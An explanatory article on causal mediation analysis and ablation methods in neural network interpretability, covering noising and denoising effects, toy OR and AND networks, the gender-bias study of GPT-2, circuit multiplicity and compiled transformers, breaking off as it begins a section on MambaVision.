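# Mediation analysis and interventional controls in the study of neural network mechanisms

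## What mediation analysis measures and how it is done inside a network

Mediation analysis is a method of causal inference that divides the effect of a cause on an outcome into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Epidemiologists gave the method its modern form in the early 1990s. Since 2020, researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks have applied it to language models, treating a neuron, a group of neurons or another internal component as the mediator.

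In much of this research, a researcher removes what one internal part of a model contributes, sees a behaviour stop, and concludes that the part is the mechanism of that behaviour. This inference has a basis in David Lewis's 1973 proposal that an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that first circulated in 2024, starts from this definition. Removing a part tests only the second condition. Causal dependence is also not enough to make a part the mechanism. In the causality literature, from which the survey takes the term, a mechanism is a whole causal chain from cause to effect, and a single part is at most one link in it.

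Inferring a part's role from the effect of removing it can fail in either direction. If two parts can each produce a behaviour, removing one may change nothing even though it was contributing. Conversely, removing a part may stop a behaviour that the part cannot produce by itself. Both failures depend on alternative pathways, which are routes from input to output that bypass the part being tested.

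### The parts of a transformer and the ways to change them

Nearly all the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately and consists of neurons that output one number each. Every head and every MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum at each position that all later components take as input. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments,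 has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

The residual stream carries earlier outputs forward past each component. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out that the architecture guarantees such a bypass for any mediator a researcher might pick. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in the same layer.

Researchers must choose which part of the network to treat as the mediator, and each option has drawbacks. Layers are easy to search because a model has only a few dozen, but each carries many features at once, so learning that a layer matters explains little. Although a computer can still go through the many neurons one by one, many of them respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues imagine one that fires for capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Attention heads have the same problem,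 and each outputs a long list of numbers, whereas a neuron outputs one. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, such as d = α·a₁ + β·a₂ + …, and may match a human concept better than any neuron does. But there are infinitely many directions, and researchers have to find the weights by fitting extra parameters that are not part of the network, which introduces further errors.

After picking a part, the researcher changes its activation, which is the number or numbers it outputs on a given input. There are three main ways to do this.

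Ablation replaces a part's activation to remove what the part contributed. The replacement may be zero, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on another input (resampling). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that some studies add random noise and others insert zeros, and that the field has no consensus on which is best.

Activation patching copies a part's activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on two matched inputs, one that produces the behaviour (the clean run) and one that does not (the corrupted run). Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, while denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see what restores it. Ablation by resampling is the same as noising if the replacement activation comes from the matched corrupted input.

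Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activation h with strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. Researchers have used it to push models towards concepts as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. A steering experiment shows that adding v can change the output, but it doesn't show whether the model uses v on ordinary inputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why patching gives more specific information than ablation. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns this landmark, and that it states a location. Zeroing a component will hurt the answer if the component matters for any of these facts. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the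 language, so in each case an effect points to components that process that difference.

This precision means that the method misses components that behave alike on both prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that handle the two names, but not those that register that the answer should be a country. The corrupted input can also bias the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that different methods of corrupting the input could lead to different conclusions about which components matter, and reported tentative evidence that some of these methods put the model into states it does not normally enter.

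### Direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, posted online in 2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the mathematics of mediation for both linear and nonlinear systems. One of his examples is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Here the drug is the cause, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome.

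The direct effect is the change in an untreated patient's outcome if the patient took the drug but kept taking the same amount of aspirin as without it. A manufacturer planning a version of the drug that does not cause headaches needs to know this effect. The indirect effect is the change if the patient did not take the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it, so that any change is due to the aspirin.

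Pearl distinguishes these "natural" effects from a "controlled" direct effect, for which the experimenter fixes everyone's aspirin at one prescribed dose. In a network, patching gives a part the value it would have had on another input, as in the natural effects. Setting a part to zero or to an average instead prescribes a value that might not occur on any input. Such an ablation therefore does not measure the indirect effects defined below, even when the resulting drop in performance looks like an indirect effect.

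Let a be the clean input, a' the corrupted input, M the mediator, and Y the measure of output, such as a probability or the logit difference (the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one). M(a') is the value of M on the corrupted input, and Y(a, M(a')) is the output when the model runs on the clean input with M held at that value. Four runs of the model provide all the values the analysis needs.

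| Run | Input | Value of M | In the aspirin example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | clean | clean | drug, with the aspirin that follows from it |
| Y(a') | corrupted | corrupted | no drug, usual aspirin |
| Y(a, M(a')) | clean | corrupted | drug, usual aspirin |
| Y(a', M(a)) | corrupted | clean | no drug, aspirin as if on the drug |

From these come five quantities, each of them an average over many input pairs in practice:

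- Total effect = Y(a) − Y(a')
- Noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))
- Denoising effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')
- Pure direct effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')
- Interaction = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the interaction. It measures how far M's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. A positive value means that M does more when everything around it is in its clean state, and a negative value means that it does less. Adding up the terms gives

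total effect = denoising effect + pure direct effect + interaction.

The names of these quantities differ between authors. Pearl calls the denoising effect the "natural indirect effect". The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following James Robins and Sander Greenland, calls it the pure indirect effect (PIE) and uses "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for the noising effect. The abbreviations here follow VanderWeele's usage. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl also adopted the "pure" direct effect that Robins and Greenland had defined in 1992 and renamed it "natural".

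The noising effect and the pure direct effect always sum to the total effect, because the noising effect contains the whole interaction. The denoising effect and the pure direct effect sum to the total only when the interaction is zero. The interaction is always zero in a linear system, so the noising and denoising effects are equal and there is a single measure of how much of the effect goes through M. In a nonlinear system, the two may differ.

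Pearl describes a patient for whom the noising and denoising effects are as far apart as they can be. This patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. With both, the patient recovers, which is scored as Y(a) = 1. With the drug alone, aspirin alone, or neither, the patient does not recover, and the score is 0. The pure direct effect and the denoising effect are therefore both 0, while the total effect is 1 and comes entirely from the interaction between the drug and aspirin. The share of the recovery that depended on aspirin is 100% by the noising effect and 0% by the denoising effect.

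### Two toy networks

The same arithmetic works for very small networks. Suppose the input is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and it feeds two parts, M and B, that each copy it. M is the part under test and B is the alternative pathway. The examples below differ only in how the output combines M and B.

In the OR network the output is Y = max(M, B), so either M or B alone can turn it on. The output is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Putting M's corrupted value into the clean run sets M to 0 but leaves B at 1, so the output stays at 1 and the noising effect is 1 − 1 = 0. Putting M's clean value into the corrupted run sets M to 1 but leaves B at 0, so the output rises to 1 and the denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1.

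In the AND network the output is Y = M·B, so it is 1 only when both parts are on. The clean and corrupted runs again give 1 and 0. Corrupting M in the clean run gives 0·1 = 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and the noising effect is 1. Using the clean M in the corrupted run gives 1·0 = 0, so the output stays at 0 and the denoising effect is 0.

The last row of the table adds a network that sums its parts, for comparison.

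| Network | Y(a) | Y(a') | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a', M(a)) | Noising | Denoising | Direct | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(M, B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND: M·B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum: M + B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who uses only ablation would conclude that M is irrelevant in the OR network, even though M can produce the whole output by itself. In the AND network, the same researcher would conclude that M is the mechanism, even though M produces nothing by itself and ablating B would have the same effect. M and B have identical roles within each network, so nothing about M makes it "the" mechanism in either one.

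According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. Each result depends on the state of the rest of the network, which is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising. Both results hold for the chosen pair of inputs and may change with another pair.

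The qualification is easiest to forget when a result is null. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that introduces these methods to non-experts, uses the example of a denoising experiment that patches activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer shifts from Rome to Paris. It correctly treats a shift as evidence that the activation was causally sufficient in that context. If the output does not change, its explanation is that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". The AND network is a counterexample, because M holds the relevant information but the output does not change until B has received its share.

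Successful denoising also needs careful interpretation, because it can make a part appear responsible for computation done earlier in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings (the lists of numbers with which the model represents the two words at the start), while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value comes from a run in which the embeddings and the head had already had their effect, so restoring that value restores the result of everything before it. Denoising therefore finds a point through which enough of the signal passes, but the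 computation may have happened earlier.

How common such junctions are in real networks has to be measured. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves in general form what the toy cases suggest. Noising and denoising both recover every input to an additive junction. Noising also recovers every input to an AND junction but misses inputs to an OR junction, while denoising does the reverse. A search that goes through connections one at a time does slightly better, because once it has removed one arm of an OR junction as useless, the other arm becomes indispensable and the search keeps it. Which arm survives depends on the order of the search.

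They then searched GPT-2 small with both noising and denoising. They labelled connections AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising found them, and additive if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two randomly chosen connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. Removing one connection did little in the OR groups, hurt about as much as removing two in the AND groups, and hurt clearly less than removing two in the additive groups. On a task in which the model has to supply a name, connections in the same OR group almost always served the same function, while those in the same AND group served different functions.

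The classification is somewhat fragile because it assumes that the two searches keep about the same number of connections. If one keeps many more, the classification mislabels additive connections. Chen and colleagues also concede that a circuit with the missing OR connections restored reproduces the model's output no better than an ordinary circuit. This is expected, because a redundant connection adds nothing as long as the alternative connection works.

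### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this framework to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, to find out which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes about occupations. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she". They measured the output as the probability of the anti-stereotypical word divided by that of the stereotypical one, here 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", and the ratio rose to about 13.1.

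They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6 using these rounded ratios. They then averaged such effects over 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112.28 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in an untrained copy with random weights, which shows that training produced the effect.

To test a neuron, they ran the model on the "nurse" sentence and set the neuron's value at the position of "nurse" to the value it takes when the word is "man". If the ratio moved towards "he", the neuron mediated part of the effect. In the notation above, "man" is the input a, "nurse" is a', and the operation is denoising. They called the result the natural indirect effect, following Pearl's usage.

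The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). Changing "she" to "he" gave the second input. The mediator was the head's pattern of attention from the pronoun back to the earlier words. One head in layer 5 attended directly to the occupation that the stereotype favours. In 2019, Jesse Vig, the first author, had looked at attention patterns and linked the same head to working out what a pronoun refers to.

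They summed up their findings in three words: the effects were sparse, synergistic and decomposable.

They used "sparse" to mean that a small part of the network carried most of the effect. Patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six that their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all neurons. These results show that small sets of components are sufficient to produce the effect. Other sets may also be sufficient, as the OR network shows, and the experiment did not test whether the bias would remain if those ten heads were removed.

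"Synergistic" here means that patching the neurons together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Patching all neurons in GPT-2 small at once gave an effect of 112.3, whereas the effects of patching them one at a time added up to only 4.0. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the two numbers were 225.2 and 2.9. By contrast, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model.

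Part of this contrast may come from the measure. Suppose that M triples a ratio and the rest of the network doubles it, with neither affecting what the other does. Starting from 1, the four runs give 1, 3, 2 and 6, so the interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 even though the two parts act independently. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add and the interaction is zero. If many neurons each multiplied the ratio by a factor slightly above 1 and their joint effect were 112, their separate effects would sum to roughly the natural logarithm of 113, or 4.7. The sum for GPT-2 small was 4.0, which is fairly close, but for GPT-2 XL it was 2.9, well below the corresponding 5.4. Averaging over very unequal prompts makes the comparison rough. For the heads, the total effect in GPT-2 small was only about 0.25, and when factors are that close to 1, multiplying them and adding them give nearly the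 same result. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on how models read sentences like "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", switched to the logarithm of an odds ratio to guarantee that the total effect would decompose.

Finally, Vig and colleagues called the effects decomposable, meaning that the heads' direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total effect, both for each of the strongest heads alone and for all heads together. They described this as surprising in such a nonlinear model. They showed that the effects sum this way when the change from corrupting M in the clean run equals the change from restoring M in the corrupted run. This means that noising and denoising give about the same effect and the interaction is close to zero.

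### What a network makes easy, and what it does not

Medical researchers cannot observe the quantities that Pearl defined. They can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment only by treating that patient, who is then no longer untreated. Randomising two groups does not help, because the definition combines two conditions within one person. Much of Pearl's paper is therefore about assumptions that let researchers estimate the average effects from data they can obtain. The central assumption is, roughly, that once certain background factors are known, how a patient would respond to a given dose of aspirin gives no information about how much aspirin the patient would have taken in the other condition.

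This assumption is unnecessary for a trained network. A researcher can run the same sentence through the same weights any number of times, store every activation, and then produce Y(a, M(a')) by overwriting one of them. Vig and colleagues considered this the major advantage of their approach over studying patients. A researcher can do all four runs for every input pair, so the only remaining uncertainty is how well the chosen pairs represent the behaviour.

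Perfect access to the four runs does nothing to reduce the interaction, however, which is a property of the network and of the pair of inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive its size. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two inputs and δ_B the change in the output of everything that bypasses M. If the output varies smoothly with the residual stream, then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

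where H̄ is the average curvature of the output measure (its matrix of second derivatives) over the region that the four runs span. The interaction vanishes if the change of input leaves M or its bypass untouched, or if the output responds to the two changes additively. Otherwise it tends to grow as the two inputs become more different and as the later layers respond less linearly.

This may explain the near-additivity found in 2020. Changing a single pronoun from "she" to "he" moves the activations very little, so the interaction was likely to be small. The result may be due as much to the similarity of the two prompts as to GPT-2 itself. Even so, when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by each effect on gender-bias data, the two rankings correlated at only 0.60.

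Mediators also interact. In the OR network, ablating M or B alone removes none of the effect, while ablating both removes all of it, so the joint result can't be inferred from the single-part results. Detecting such interactions requires testing parts jointly, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which is a manageable number to test, but about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers therefore search greedily or start from a guess about which parts do the same job.

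Interaction and alternative pathways are difficulties even when an intervention does exactly what the researcher intends. Real interventions can also do something else. When an ablation removes a behaviour, at least four explanations compete with the claim that the ablated part is its mechanism:

- General damage: the intervention degrades the model's output as a whole, and the behaviour is lost along with much else.
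- An enabling part: the part maintains a condition that the behaviour needs, as a power supply does for a radio, and computes nothing specific to it.
- An off-distribution state: the intervention creates an internal state that no ordinary input produces, and the output reflects the network's reaction to that state.
- A mixed-up direction: the direction that the researcher altered carries several things, and the effect came from one that the researcher did not have in mind.

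## Removing parts of a system whose workings are known

A researcher who ablates part of a trained language model usually has no correct explanation of how the model works to compare the result with. The workings of an engineered machine are known, and for a very small network a computer can at least test every possible explanation. Researchers have used both kinds of system to study what removing parts can reveal.

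### A processor running three video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. Electrical engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers (small stores for numbers) and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A method that works should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

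Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every one. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours of one animal. They disabled the transistors one at a time and recorded whether the machine still drew the first frame of each game.

| Number of transistors | Result of disabling any one of them |
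|---|---|
| 1,560 | All three games fail |
| 200 | Two games fail |
| 186 | One game fails |
| 1,565 | All three games still start |

(These figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

A transistor on this chip does something small and general, such as helping an adder to add, so Jonas and Kording reject the idea that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". All three games use the same adders, but each game runs its own sequence of instructions and so takes the chip through different states before the first frame appears. Suppose that a transistor matters only when a sum carries over into the eighth binary digit, and that only Donkey Kong produces such a sum while starting up. Disabling the transistor, which only carries the digit, will then stop Donkey Kong and neither of the other two games, but it would also stop a fourth game that needed the same carry.

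The transistors that every game needs cause a different problem. The figures imply that, averaged over the three games, disabling a randomly chosen transistor stops a game half the time. Someone who tested only Donkey Kong would list at least 1,560 transistors as "necessary", and the other two games would also need at least 80% of them. Most of the list would be enabling parts, in the terms of the four rival explanations.

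The other 1,565 transistors may still be useful. The test ended at the first frame, so a transistor that matters only after play begins would count as unnecessary.

How a transistor is disabled also matters. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high, which kept the transistor permanently on. This is closer to setting a neuron to a fixed high value than to removing it. A transistor stuck on may send wrong signals to parts of the chip that would have worked without it, so forcing the transistors off might have produced a different list.

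Watching the chip without interfering was no more informative. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, so they looked tuned to it by the usual standards of neuroscience. But Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness. If disabling one of these had also stopped a game, a researcher would have had two misleading kinds of evidence that it helped draw the picture.

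"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that removing transistors would have been more useful if the experimenters had controlled the code the chip ran. The three games were too complicated to isolate any function of the chip. If the chip had instead repeated one arithmetic operation at every step, the transistors whose loss caused errors would have been the ones that operation needs. Someone who already suspected that the chip had adders could have looked for one this way.

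The comparison with neural networks has limits, because people designed the chip and it has less redundancy than a brain. A trained network may have more substitutes for its parts, so removing one part would more often have no visible effect. But one pattern from the chip recurs in language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits, which are small sets of components that are causally responsible for a behaviour. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific to a task, because circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. These layers resemble the 1,560 transistors that every game needs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks but not consistent.

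### Many explanations of one logic gate

The chip has one correct description at the level of its gates, and the experiments failed to find it. It is less clear that a trained network has a single correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this question using networks small enough for a computer to list and test all the candidate explanations.

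Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A mechanistic explanation has to state which logic gates the network combines and which neurons act as those gates. Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

Many researchers first look for a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible sub-network by deleting everything outside it and running what was left on test data, and they called a circuit perfect if it made no errors. They then searched each perfect circuit, layer by layer, for every way to read a neuron's activations as the 0s and 1s output by a logic gate whose inputs were the neurons before it.

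Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a candidate, they run the network on one input, replace the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, and make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. They then check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. The mapping between algorithm and neurons is perfect if the outputs match for every pair of inputs.

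The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. For the second approach, Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. The network therefore implements two different algorithms by the usual causal test, each in several places.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. They had expected this, reasoning that a network trained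 on more tasks has less spare capacity.

To keep the search manageable in the repeated experiments, Méloux and colleagues considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so those counts miss any larger circuits. Two circuits also count as different if they differ by a single connection, and two interpretations if they differ by a single gate, so the 45,500 explanations represent far fewer substantially different accounts of how the network works.

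The counts also show that ablating one connection at a time finds every connection that all perfect circuits share, along with some that only cancel others. Deleting a shared connection from the full network must cause errors, since otherwise the rest of the network would be a perfect circuit without it. But deleting a connection can also cause errors when some perfect circuits don't contain it. For example, if the output is x + f − g, where f and g carry the same signal and cancel out, deleting g alone spoils the output, although x alone is a perfect circuit.

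Researchers commonly write of "the circuit" for a behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues collected examples from well-known papers. Their results show that a circuit that passes the test may be only one of several that would. Passing means that its parts can produce the behaviour when everything else is removed, as M and B each can in the OR network.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this carries over to large models, though they did train a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits in language models. It proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible sets of connections grows so fast with the size of the model that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same output. If the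 model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, small differences between these outputs do not change the answer.

Trained language models can also have alternative circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a researcher might report as the cause of a model's answer and tested every subset of them, in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

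Separate networks that behave identically can differ internally too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were right every time. The smallest set of units that carried the answer in at least 90% of swaps contained two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one.

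### Transformers compiled from programs

The tiny networks allow a complete search, but nobody designed them, so no explanation is correct by construction. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because the weights come from the program and not from training, researchers know what every attention head and MLP layer computes and can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

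*InterpBench* (2024) contains transformers that are somewhat closer to ordinary ones. Each of 85 models was trained so that its heads and MLP layers play the parts that a compiled program assigns to them. The circuit is therefore known, even though the weights come from training. One more model follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for a name-prediction task in GPT-2.

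Compiled transformers are mainly useful for exposing faulty methods, since a method that cannot recover the compiled program has a serious fault. Success is less informative, because compiled transformers mostly lack the interaction that makes trained ones difficult to analyze. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every mediator and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the mediator changed the output.

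This is because the compiler gives each variable of the program a separate set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation uses only the variables it needs. Changing one variable therefore affects only the operations that use it. An interaction can arise only if one of these operations also uses something else that differs between the two inputs, as when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects of the mediator and its bypass add up, as in the network Y = M + B.

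Noising and denoising agree when there is no interaction, so a test on these 99 programs cannot show which of the two to trust in trained models, where they often disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 XL's attention heads by their noising and denoising effects on a year-comparison task, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.10. A method may do well on compiled programs because it is never tested on an OR or an AND there. The figures for the compiled programs may not hold for the transformers that the InterpBench developers trained to imitate them.

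The *Tracr* paper acknowledges a more basic limit, that nobody is likely ever to compile a complete language model. Model workings that are easy to write as a program may also be easy to find for the same reason.

### Whether several explanations do any harm

Méloux and colleagues discuss a possible reply to their result: if the purpose of an explanation is to predict and control a network, it may not matter that several explanations pass the test, so long as they all lead to the same predictions. Physicists have long accepted both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

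Some of the variety is certainly harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so one circuit will always have several interpretations. For example, a description in terms of gates does not contradict one in terms of adders. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded this kind of variety by comparing only explanations at the same level.

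For the rest, the reply depends on a factual claim, namely that the surviving explanations agree about interventions. One of Méloux and colleagues' own examples shows how they can disagree. For a circuit in another XOR network, they list all 24 interpretations. The circuit has two neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second (here P and Q). Two of the interpretations assign the same gates to all four:

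- The first-layer neurons compute NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0).
- P is 0 if NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, and 1 otherwise.
- Q is 1 if NAND or NOR is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The two interpretations differ only in the output neuron, which computes "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other. The table shows what each implies.

| Run | NAND | NOR | P | Q | Output if "not P" | Output if "Q and not P" |
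|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 0, 1, with Q patched from 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two interpretations agree on all ordinary inputs but disagree once a researcher patches Q. In the first, Q has no influence on the output, so ablating it changes nothing. In the second, ablating Q removes the behaviour. The experiment in the last row would count against one of them, but it sets both P and Q to 0, a combination that no ordinary input produces. Interpretations that agree on everything the network normally does can therefore disagree about what happens when a part is removed.

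The 159 mappings had already passed an interventional test, but it swaps only one variable of the algorithm at a time and covers only the neurons included in the mapping. Méloux and colleagues note that causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, also requires an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

The evidence from language models is mixed. The best support for the reply comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026). They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to supply D. They built the sequences from tokens at four frequency levels, from rare to common, and from a mixture of these. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

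The circuits for different token frequencies were interchangeable in use, although they looked specialised, with larger circuits for rarer tokens. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency level also improved performance at the others. The connections common to most levels were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated searches under the same condition found different circuits that did the same thing.

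A null result like this could mean that the tests failed to detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed advantages of about one to three percentage points of accuracy or less, or specialisation at particular positions in the text.

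They also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, rather than only the connections their search selected. These unacknowledged extra connections raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so it is not surprising that many circuits pass.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite conclusion for name prediction in GPT-2 small. Mahale asked whether two competent auditors of the same model would file the same explanation, as they might have to under the EU AI Act. The study varied seven defensible choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the corrupted inputs and the score for judging a circuit. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of these circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

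The circuits also led to contradictory accounts. The most common result (41%) was a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) was a small one mainly in the late layers. Mahale compared how the circuits functioned and found agreement hardly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

These two results are less contradictory than they appear, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the search method, whereas Mahale changed the method. Some of Mahale's scores measure what a circuit can do by itself, and others the damage from removing it. As the OR and AND networks show, these are different questions with different correct answers. This can explain only part of the disagreement, since the accounts still differed in 59% of pairs even when a single score was used throughout. When Mahale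 compared only circuits of equal size, and asked only whether they lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Mahale's result covers one model and one task, so it cannot show how often such disagreement occurs elsewhere.

The reply therefore holds in some cases and fails in others, and only further interventions can show which case applies. Even where it holds, it is more useful for predicting the model's output than for removing a behaviour. If several circuits can each do the copying, cutting one may not stop it unless the cut affects the core they share.

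## Comparing an ablation with an equally large random one

Alternative pathways can hide what a part contributes, but an ablation can also exaggerate it, because overwriting an activation disturbs the rest of the network whether or not the old value was useful. To find out how much of the damage comes from the disturbance alone, a researcher can compare the ablation with a change of the same size in the same place that is unrelated to what the part computed. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) made this comparison for every block they ablated in an image classifier.

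### Twelve blocks of MambaVision

MambaVision combines two ways of moving information between parts of an image. Attention compares positions directly, while Mamba, a newer alternative, reads them in sequence and keeps a running memory. Only the last two of the network's four stages contain Mamba and attention blocks, and in each of those the Mamba blocks come first. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six blocks of each type. It correctly classifies 82.19% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

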